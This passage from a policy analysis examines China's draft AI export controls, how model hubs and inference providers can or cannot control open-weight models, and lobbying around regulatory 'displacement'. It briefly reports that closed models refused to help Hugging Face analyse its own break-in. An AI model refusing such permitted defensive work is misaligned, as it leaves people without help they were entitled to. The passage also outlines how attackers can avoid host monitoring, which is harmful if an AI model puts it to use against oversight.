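Because of the API exemption, the draft would not stop an American company from moving its work from Claude to Kimi. The draft still matters for the fourth premise, because if Beijing refused licences for new weights, foreign users could reach the newest Chinese models only through services that the operators can monitor.

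The effect on open-weight releases depends on what an automatic licence involves. The ministry promises that companies will be able to export more or less as soon as they report, but Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatically licensing technology exports. For imported goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days. A similar wait would add two weeks to the capability lag, about as long as Moonshot took to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after opening its API.

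Colville also expects that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). This would matter most for models whose weights are still private.

### The registration duty already in force

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let control of it pass to a foreign owner. They must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue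 that included an interim register, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

It is unclear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights. A licence such as MIT lets people abroad use the model, so publication seems to fit the ministry's description. The form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. But the law firm Akin still considered the scope of the duty unsettled on 20 November (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

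The rule on foreign ownership would make it harder for a Chinese developer to escape the controls by moving abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the proposed catalogue, they could control a similar sale through export licensing.

### What has happened since October

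The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test so far. Moonshot published its weights within three weeks of the draft, even though the model is well above the proposed size limit and the registration requirement was already in force. Moonshot may have registered the release, but there is no sign that officials delayed it.

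Other developers have been more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, as Moonshot had with K3.1 Pro. The draft gives developers a reason to weaken such abilities, because technology on the prohibited list could not get an ordinary licence. But the prohibition may apply mainly to systems built for attacks on sensitive targets, so it might not cover a general-purpose model.

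The draft cannot explain all of these decisions. Moonshot must have planned its changes to K3.1 Pro's training before 16 October. The company may have anticipated the rules, since the commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July. Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, which is large enough to need a licence if the draft becomes final. Reuters' source, however, blamed the delay partly on American defences against distillation.

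When the July meetings became public, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* suggested two signs that Beijing was limiting open releases: developers that had published their best models would start keeping them closed, or open-weight models would come with government-required limits. Qwen4-Max resembles the first sign and K3.1 Pro the second, but only weakly. Alibaba had usually kept its Max models closed, apparently for commercial reasons, and Moonshot has not said that anyone ordered it to filter K3.1 Pro's training data.

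### Why Beijing might want the controls

The ministry presents the draft as a security measure. It warns that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and says the technology must stay under human control. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, likewise argues that the danger comes from the uncontrolled spread of such tools. The proposed ban on malicious-code systems fits this explanation well, but automatic licences for weights fit it badly because, if everyone gets one, they do not keep a dangerous model from anyone. ChinaTalk considers the restriction on frontier models mainly a way to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, though Xi Jinping has described such protection as part of national security.

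If security is the main motive, Beijing would tighten limits on Chinese developers as their models became more dangerous, even if Washington did nothing. A pause in the United States would therefore not leave them unrestrained. But the limits would cover the dangers that worry Beijing. They might remove a model's ability to attack power stations but leave it just as useful for defrauding people abroad.

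*中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in HK01, describes the controls as bargaining leverage against American limits on chips. Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, are a precedent. In 2025 the same ministry licensed their export so slowly that foreign manufacturers ran short. The ministry denies that the new draft targets any country, but it promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that access could depend on political relations.

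Model weights would give China less leverage than rare earths. A manufacturer needs new magnets every month, whereas someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can use it indefinitely. China could withhold only future models, and users could turn to Mistral or Amazon instead. It also could not publish weights only for friendly countries. Still, if leverage is the aim, Washington could agree to its own restrictions in exchange for Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, where they could negotiate this. Without an agreement, American restraint would give Beijing no reason to restrain its own developers.

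The third possibility is that Beijing wants the power to stop releases but does not intend to use it yet. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes this view in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*. Colville also thinks that officials mainly want to monitor releases for now, although they could later use the licences to delay or block them. This explanation fits the evidence best, because the ministry has promised automatic licences, set up a register to learn who exports what, and apparently let K3.1 Pro go ahead.

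*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many people took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Xi's next theme was security and control. Open releases have so far benefited China by putting its technology into workplaces around the world, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercutting expensive American models. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China itself might end this policy. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach a large audience.

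If Beijing is holding the power in reserve, critics of American restrictions are right for now, since nothing in the draft would stop Moonshot from publishing a stronger model while Anthropic and OpenAI paused. That might not last, because a pause would change Beijing's incentives. With American models unavailable, open weights would win China even more users. But if a Chinese model became the best in the world, publishing it would give away a lead China had never held, along with hacking abilities that others could use against Chinese networks.

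Even strict export controls would not slow training inside China. A developer without a licence to publish its weights could still improve the model, use it in China and sell access abroad through an API. The controls could prevent unmonitored copies of a more capable Chinese model from spreading, but they could not stop Chinese developers from overtaking American labs that had paused.

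## Model hubs and inference providers as control points

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who wants to limit their use has to work through the companies that store the files and run the model. These companies have considerable power over very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them, but hardly any over small ones.

### From upload to use

Kimi K3 took a typical route. Moonshot uploaded the weights to Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. People downloaded them, and some converted them to other formats and uploaded the results. Inference providers loaded the model onto their servers and sold access, while some customers rented servers and ran it themselves. At each step somebody could have intervened:

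| Step | Who can intervene | What they can do | Cost to an ordinary user | Cost to a determined user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Hub | Refuse or delete the files | A search for another source | Little, once a copy exists elsewhere |
| Download | Hub or developer | Log visitors, ask for contact details, refuse access | A form and a wait | A false name or someone else's copy |
| Compressed or altered copies | Hub | Delete copies it finds | A search for another copy | Almost none, since they can make their own |
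| Inference provider | Provider | Filter requests, check identity, close accounts | Payment details, an occasional refusal | A new account or another provider |
| Rented servers | Data-centre operator | Check identity, close accounts, usually without seeing requests | Too expensive for a large model | About $64 an hour for K3 |
| Own hardware | Nobody | Nothing | Out of reach for K3, easy for a small model | The price of the hardware |

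Hugging Face lets visitors download most models without an account. A developer can instead require people to request access to its files. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the developer accepts or rejects each request, and can later withdraw permission or download a report of who has access. Withdrawing permission prevents further downloads but does not delete the copy on the user's disk.

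Meta requires users to get approval before they can access some of its models. In August 2026, hallowheart posted *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, asking Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, an image-analysis model. The applicant gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university under American export restrictions, but the post does not include a reason for the refusal. A gate like this stops few people who are willing to look for copies elsewhere. Another user who had been refused access learned in the Hugging Face forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* that Meta's staff make these decisions and that other copies were available.

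### Why the largest models need a host

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at 4 bits (half a byte) each they need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Part of the difference comes from a scaling factor that the format stores for every 32 weights, and Moonshot also left some parts of the model uncompressed, as SemiAnalysis notes.

A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone would fill 44 of them. Compressing the model further, to 2 bits per weight, would reduce its quality somewhat and still require 22 cards.

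Moonshot recommends that companies with many customers run K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips in AI data centres. Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3* explains that the chips have to exchange data constantly because the model uses 16 of its 896 "experts" (separate blocks of weights) for each token. K3 can run on far fewer chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a popular free program, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how a user got it working on 16 older Nvidia chips.

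The server company Hyperstack told customers in *Kimi K3* (2026), before the model's release, that one eight-chip server would not be enough to run it. After the release, Hyperstack ran the model on rented hardware for $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens through its API, so $64 would buy about 21 million, far more than most people send in an hour. Nearly all ordinary users of a model this large will therefore depend on a host.

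Heavy users, however, might pay no more to run a private copy of a model than to use an inference provider. The 1.4 billion input tokens used in Vapor Panda's intrusion would have cost about $4,200 at K3's list price. The same amount would pay for 66 hours on rented servers. If the servers could process the tokens in that time, an attacker could run a private copy at no extra cost, and no inference provider would see the requests.

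### Models that run on a laptop

Small models don't need a host. The 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 takes up about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on one gaming card or a well-equipped laptop. Gomes notes that cloud companies can't see this use when people run models with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. GLM-5.2, which the attackers who used Cairn favoured, is harder to run without a host. Its 744 billion weights would need 372 gigabytes at 4 bits, or three of the H200 chips in that user's set-up, which a well-funded criminal group could buy.

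Small models quickly gain capabilities that once required much larger ones. Stanford's AI Index tracked the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and by 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the memory required fell from 270 gigabytes to 1.9 gigabytes.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best model that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. The best open-weight models of any size were then about three months behind the frontier on average, so the single-card models trailed them by perhaps three to nine months. Controls on the hosts of a new large model may therefore delay home users by less than a year. The delay could be longer for dangerous work, because these estimates rely on public benchmarks rather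 than long hacking tasks, where weaker models fall further behind.

### What Hugging Face refuses and removes

Hugging Face can remove anything at its sole discretion, according to *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face's content policy forbids material designed to break into computers or generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company evidently does not apply this rule to general-purpose models. It hosts the GLM models and used one itself after the July break-in, although a broad reading of the rule might cover GLM-5.3, which attempted every hacking task that Irregular gave it.

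The company's partner Protect AI also scans uploaded files for viruses, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects the person who downloads a model but doesn't test what the model could do to others.

Enforcement depends largely on complaints. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer's journalists had identified. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics tried nine image-editing tools on the site, and seven produced fake nude images without attempts to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). If Hugging Face misses tools with such an obvious harmful use, it is unlikely to catch a general model whose altered weights look like any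 others. It could find many altered language models by searching for the labels that advertise them, but their makers could then drop the labels.

Hugging Face can also be inconsistent about which models it removes. It took down models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but left up similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

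### What inference providers check

Inference providers can see requests, and their contracts generally allow them to act on what they find. Databricks' *Terms of Use Kimi Moonshot Models*, for example, lets the company cut off a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Such terms don't show how closely providers monitor requests. In 2025 Amazon's Bedrock service screened requests automatically for abuse but did not store them by default, and OpenRouter kept prompts only with the customer's consent. Businesses value that privacy, but a provider without records can't review an attacker's earlier requests.

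Competition weakens these checks further. Seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day of its release, according to Willison. If each independently had an 80% chance of catching a particular attacker (an invented figure), an attacker who tried all seven would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷) of getting past at least one. If the providers shared their bans, the first to catch him could get him banned by all of them, at least until he came back under another name.

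Moonshot AI has some influence over the larger hosts because its K3 licence, like the one for K3.1 Pro, requires them to sign a separate agreement. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform exceeds the revenue threshold of $20 million a year. Moonshot could make filters a condition of these agreements, or refuse to renew them if the model proved dangerous. The licence itself has no such condition beyond a general requirement to obey the law. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, and data access was among the unresolved points, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*.

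Small hosts and private users don't need an agreement to run Kimi K3. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a small provider offered the model without one. DeepSeek and Z.ai have even less influence over hosts, because the MIT licence lets anyone sell access to their models.

American law requires hosts to refuse customers under sanctions, but the main federal attempt to require broader customer checks stalled. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. The proposal covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it would have applied to a foreigner who rented servers to run K3, but probably not to one who paid an inference provider for the model's output. The November 2026 rule on overseas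 chips gives suppliers a reason to ask who uses a data centre, but only above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, far more than K3 needs to run.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). More than 18 million people use the site to share over three million models. Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open to every model developer and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it.

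Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

Nvidia has little commercial reason to restrict downloads, since people who run large models themselves need chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also helped write the July letter in defence of open weights. But Nvidia depends on Washington for export licences, so officials could put more pressure on it than on an independent start-up. The purchase might make it easier for them to get Chinese models removed from the hub, if they wanted to.

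Developers might then go elsewhere. Hugging Face executives have attributed the company's strength in open models to its neutrality, and it had earlier turned down an investment from Nvidia, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will Remain an Open Platform*. If many developers left, the hub would lose some of its value as a control point.

### Mirrors and ModelScope

Removing a model from one hub can move it to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. It announced the ban in advance, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that these users then uploaded the files to Hugging Face.

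Those files were far smaller than K3, but K3 is not hard to copy either. It fits on a 2-terabyte drive and downloads in about three and a half hours over a gigabit connection. People could store or share the weights long before they had the hardware to run them.

The largest alternative to Hugging Face is ModelScope, a Chinese hub run by Alibaba. Chinese developers need a domestic hub because China blocks Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face links to ModelScope, and vLLM's guide directs users of Huawei's Ascend chips to a converted copy there. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove K3, users could still download it from ModelScope, which is outside American jurisdiction. Beijing could order ModelScope to remove a model but would have no authority over copies in the United States. The two governments would have to agree to take a model off both hubs, and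 even that would not affect private copies or file-sharing networks.

### How much control hosts can restore

Hosts could restore monitoring and filtering for most people who use the largest open-weight models, but it is much less certain that they do, because nobody requires it and customers can choose the least strict provider.

Better checks by hosts would weaken the displacement argument. In the earlier example, which counted only misuse, 10,000 requests caused 200 points of harm on a closed model and 500 on an open-weight one, so the break-even leakage rate was 40%. The example assumed that nothing stopped misuse on the open-weight model. If 60% of the malicious requests went through hosts, and the hosts stopped half of those, the harm would fall to 350 points and the break-even rate would rise to 57%. These figures are invented. The most dangerous users are also the most likely to avoid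 hosts.

A recall would still be partial at best. If Moonshot and the main hosts acted together, they could take K3 out of ordinary commercial use within days. That would affect businesses that relied on it, but an attacker who had saved the files could still rent servers from a company that didn't know, or didn't ask, what was running on them.

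## The argument as used in lobbying

In July 2026, officials in Washington discussed stopping American cloud companies from doing business with the developers of Chinese open-weight models. Companies on several sides warned them that a wrong decision would hand the lead in AI to someone else. Lobbyists had been giving the same warning about very different measures since at least 2024.

### California and the White House, 2024–2025

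Opponents of California's SB 1047 used two versions of the claim. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so leaving would not help, and that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. Meta objected that the bill would make it too legally risky to publish weights. Wiener's reply does not answer that objection. Meta's objection assumes that the law would reach open developers, whereas the displacement argument's fifth premise assumes that it would not.

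Opponents of the FRONTIER Act revived Meta's objection in 2026. thezvi responds that no law can address catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, so critics who insist on that guarantee would have to reject any law that addresses those risks.

By March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan, DeepSeek's R1 had made China the main subject. OpenAI's submission, quoted in Fortune (2025), asked for protection from state laws to cancel out any benefit to China "from American AI companies having to comply with overly burdensome state laws". OpenAI also urged the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). It asked for a declaration that training on copyrighted material is fair use, and said that without one "the race for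 AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before the company was widely known.

Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, used the claim in election campaigns. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee wants a single national framework instead of state laws. It first targeted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, arguing that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win. thezvi reports that one of the committee's two leaders told Politico Magazine in July 2026 that "we're the David in this situation", facing a large network of non-profits, donors and technology executives.

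### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 letters

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered several measures, including putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared these would stifle innovation had blocked them all, but some of those colleagues had since left.

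Reports differ on how serious the new discussions were. Politico's sources said senior officials discussed the issue on 20 July but did not seriously consider an outright ban, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. Five people told the New York Times that the options included sanctions, a blacklist and the ban on cloud companies' dealings, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Both accounts could be true, since officials can reject an outright ban and still consider measures that would make Chinese models hard to use in the United States.

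On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group of start-ups, asked the administration in a letter to preserve access to foreign open-weight models. The group wrote that denying access would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179 start-ups were behind the letter. They argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading, and that American developers should stay free to publish weights unless the government showed that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough.

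The letter cited a survey of founders linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their live operations on open-weight models. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified this result. Most of those companies used American hosts or their own hardware, so a ban that covered hosting or downloads would have hurt them badly, but a ban on Chinese APIs would not have affected them.

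Larger companies followed on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first version has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They conceded that open weights carry real risks, but thought a ban was the wrong response.

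OpenAI and Google were not on the first list of signatories but joined over the following weekend. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX. There were 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic was not among them.

OpenAI signed the letter 16 months after suggesting a ban on Chinese models, but its position may not have changed. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still want limits on Chinese models, as long as American open-weight models stayed legal. When journalists asked Brockman on 23 July about a ban, he avoided a direct answer, saying only that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

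### Anthropic's position on open weights

By then Anthropic faced accusations that it wanted to use safety rules to get rid of cheaper competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had written that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies approached the administration with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the labs.

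Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

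Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them. He is also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not follow their developers' intentions. He proposed three measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
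- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, while less capable ones from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

He agrees with the companies' letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wants tests to settle such questions in advance.

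The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. That is compatible with Amodei's denial if "curbs" includes limits on chips and distillation, which would slow Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights, without banning anything they publish. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* objects that Anthropic sells its best models to the American government, so its complaint about China concerns which state has the capability rather than safety. The objection applies to the chip controls, whose main purpose is to keep the United States ahead, but not to the tests, which Anthropic's own models would also have to pass.

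### How "Pacing the Frontier" answers the worry about China

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped with the wording.

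The signatories ask Washington to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts believe the labs want a neutral way to verify that everyone is slowing down together.

The letter's answer to the worry about China is therefore to slow every developer or none. It does not explain how to persuade China to take part or how to check on a developer in Beijing. Companies could also support the letter without giving up revenue yet, because it asks only for tools.

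### Opposite requests from similar warnings

Politicians used similar warnings to argue for other policies. On 30 July Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to the commerce secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. He wanted to bar all federal contractors from using Chinese models and to build up American open models as a replacement. His office said such a ban would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives".

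Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration four days later about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They argued that unpredictable restrictions on American closed models encourage customers to adopt Chinese open-weight ones, and they asked for clear rules set by law (U.S. Senate, 2026). One of the five, Adam Schiff, sponsors the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, so he evidently does not think every restriction has this effect.

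After the outcry in Silicon Valley, the White House turned to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times. Its August testing framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and a source told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately.

| Speaker | Who would gain, in the speaker's view | Request |
|---|---|---|
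| OpenAI, March 2025 | China | Relief from state laws; consider banning Chinese models |
| Leading the Future, 2025 | China | One national framework instead of state laws |
| Little Tech Association, July 2026 | Anthropic and other large American labs | Continued access to Chinese open-weight models |
| "Open Weights" signatories, July 2026 | Developers overseas | No premature restrictions on open models |
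| Senator Cotton, July 2026 | China | A ban on contractors' use of Chinese models |
| Five senators, August 2026 | Chinese open-weight developers | Predictable rules for closed models, set by law |
| Manhattan Institute, 2026 | Chinese open-weight developers | Antitrust protection for labs that agree to publish weights |

Some of these requests contradict each other. Cotton would stop some American companies from using the models that the start-ups want to keep. Almost everyone in the table agrees that Chinese models are improving and winning users, but to support a request, a speaker also has to show that a particular rule causes this shift or would reverse it. Many companies moved to Chinese models because they were cheaper, and looser rules for closed labs would not bring those customers back unless prices also fell.

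### Why a speaker's interest does not refute the argument

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, as with Nvidia, which sells chips, and Anthropic, which sells closed models. But a commercial interest doesn't refute an argument. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse its break-in, and developers can't recall published weights, whatever Nvidia or Anthropic stands to gain. If it did, the two companies' opposite claims about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers would both be false, which is impossible.

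A source's stake in a claim matters when we have to take its word. The Little Tech Association's survey and Anthropic's count of suspect exchanges with Claude both come from organisations that benefit from the result, and outsiders cannot fully check either. Sources with a stake may also leave out evidence that hurts their case. The remedy is to look for that evidence and for independent measurements.

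A statement against the speaker's interest deserves somewhat more trust. Amodei opposed a ban that would have helped his company, and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its competitors' products. But neither gave up much. The White House had already played down reports of a ban, and thezvi points out that companies lost nothing by signing the letter.

### A test for honest use

An honest version of the displacement argument has to state four things:

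1. The rule. "Regulation" could mean a three-week suspension, a testing duty or a ban on training, and these would displace very different amounts of activity. The speaker should also say whether the rule covers open-weight developers.
2. The expected leakage, even if only as a rough range. The speaker should say whether users or capability work would move to open-weight models, and how much more harm the activity would do there.
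3. The time scale. Users can switch far sooner than a developer can train a rival model.
4. The comparison. A rule for closed labs might look bad beside no rule at all, or only beside a rule that covers everyone.

Nobody can check a claim that regulation will hand the lead to China, because it gives no amount or date. A checkable claim about open-weight models might read, with invented figures: "If the government suspends the three best closed models for six months, 20% to 40% of their programming work will move to open-weight models within eight weeks. If it instead requires tests of both open and closed models, less than 5% will move."

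People who reject the argument should meet the same standard. If they say a rule will reduce risk, they should also estimate how much activity will move to open-weight models.

### The test applied to two statements

The five senators' letter is strong on the first and last points. The senators name the 12 June order and the later limits on GPT-5.6, and they compare unpredictable, case-by-case restrictions with a public process that has standards and a right of appeal.

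The senators give no leakage rate or time scale, and say only that companies and governments "may hedge" by adopting foreign models. Their evidence is also weak. They write that the share price of a Chinese lab, presumably Z.ai, roughly doubled after the suspension. But the launch of GLM-5.2 could also explain the rise, and a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customer adoption. Their other example is Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model after closed models refused to help, and they suggest that labs had made their models too cautious under government pressure. That is possible for Fable 5, which has an additional filter, but Claude Opus refused too, and the senators offer no evidence that government pressure contributed to that refusal. To their credit, they ask the administration to assess whether its actions encourage people to adopt Chinese models.

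Amodei's statement takes the other side, since he wants a new rule requiring tests of the most capable models, open and closed. He does not say which models are "sufficiently capable" or what should happen to one that fails. He also compares a ban with his three measures and explains why he thinks the measures would work better.

He recognises leakage, saying that tests would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. But he does not estimate how much risk would remain if China refused, or how long an agreement might take. His claim that a ban on use by American businesses "does nothing" about misuse is also too strong. If the ban covered hosting, casual attackers without their own hardware would have to find a foreign provider. He also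 does not compare tests that only American developers have to pass with no mandatory tests at all, which is the comparison that matters most if China stays out.
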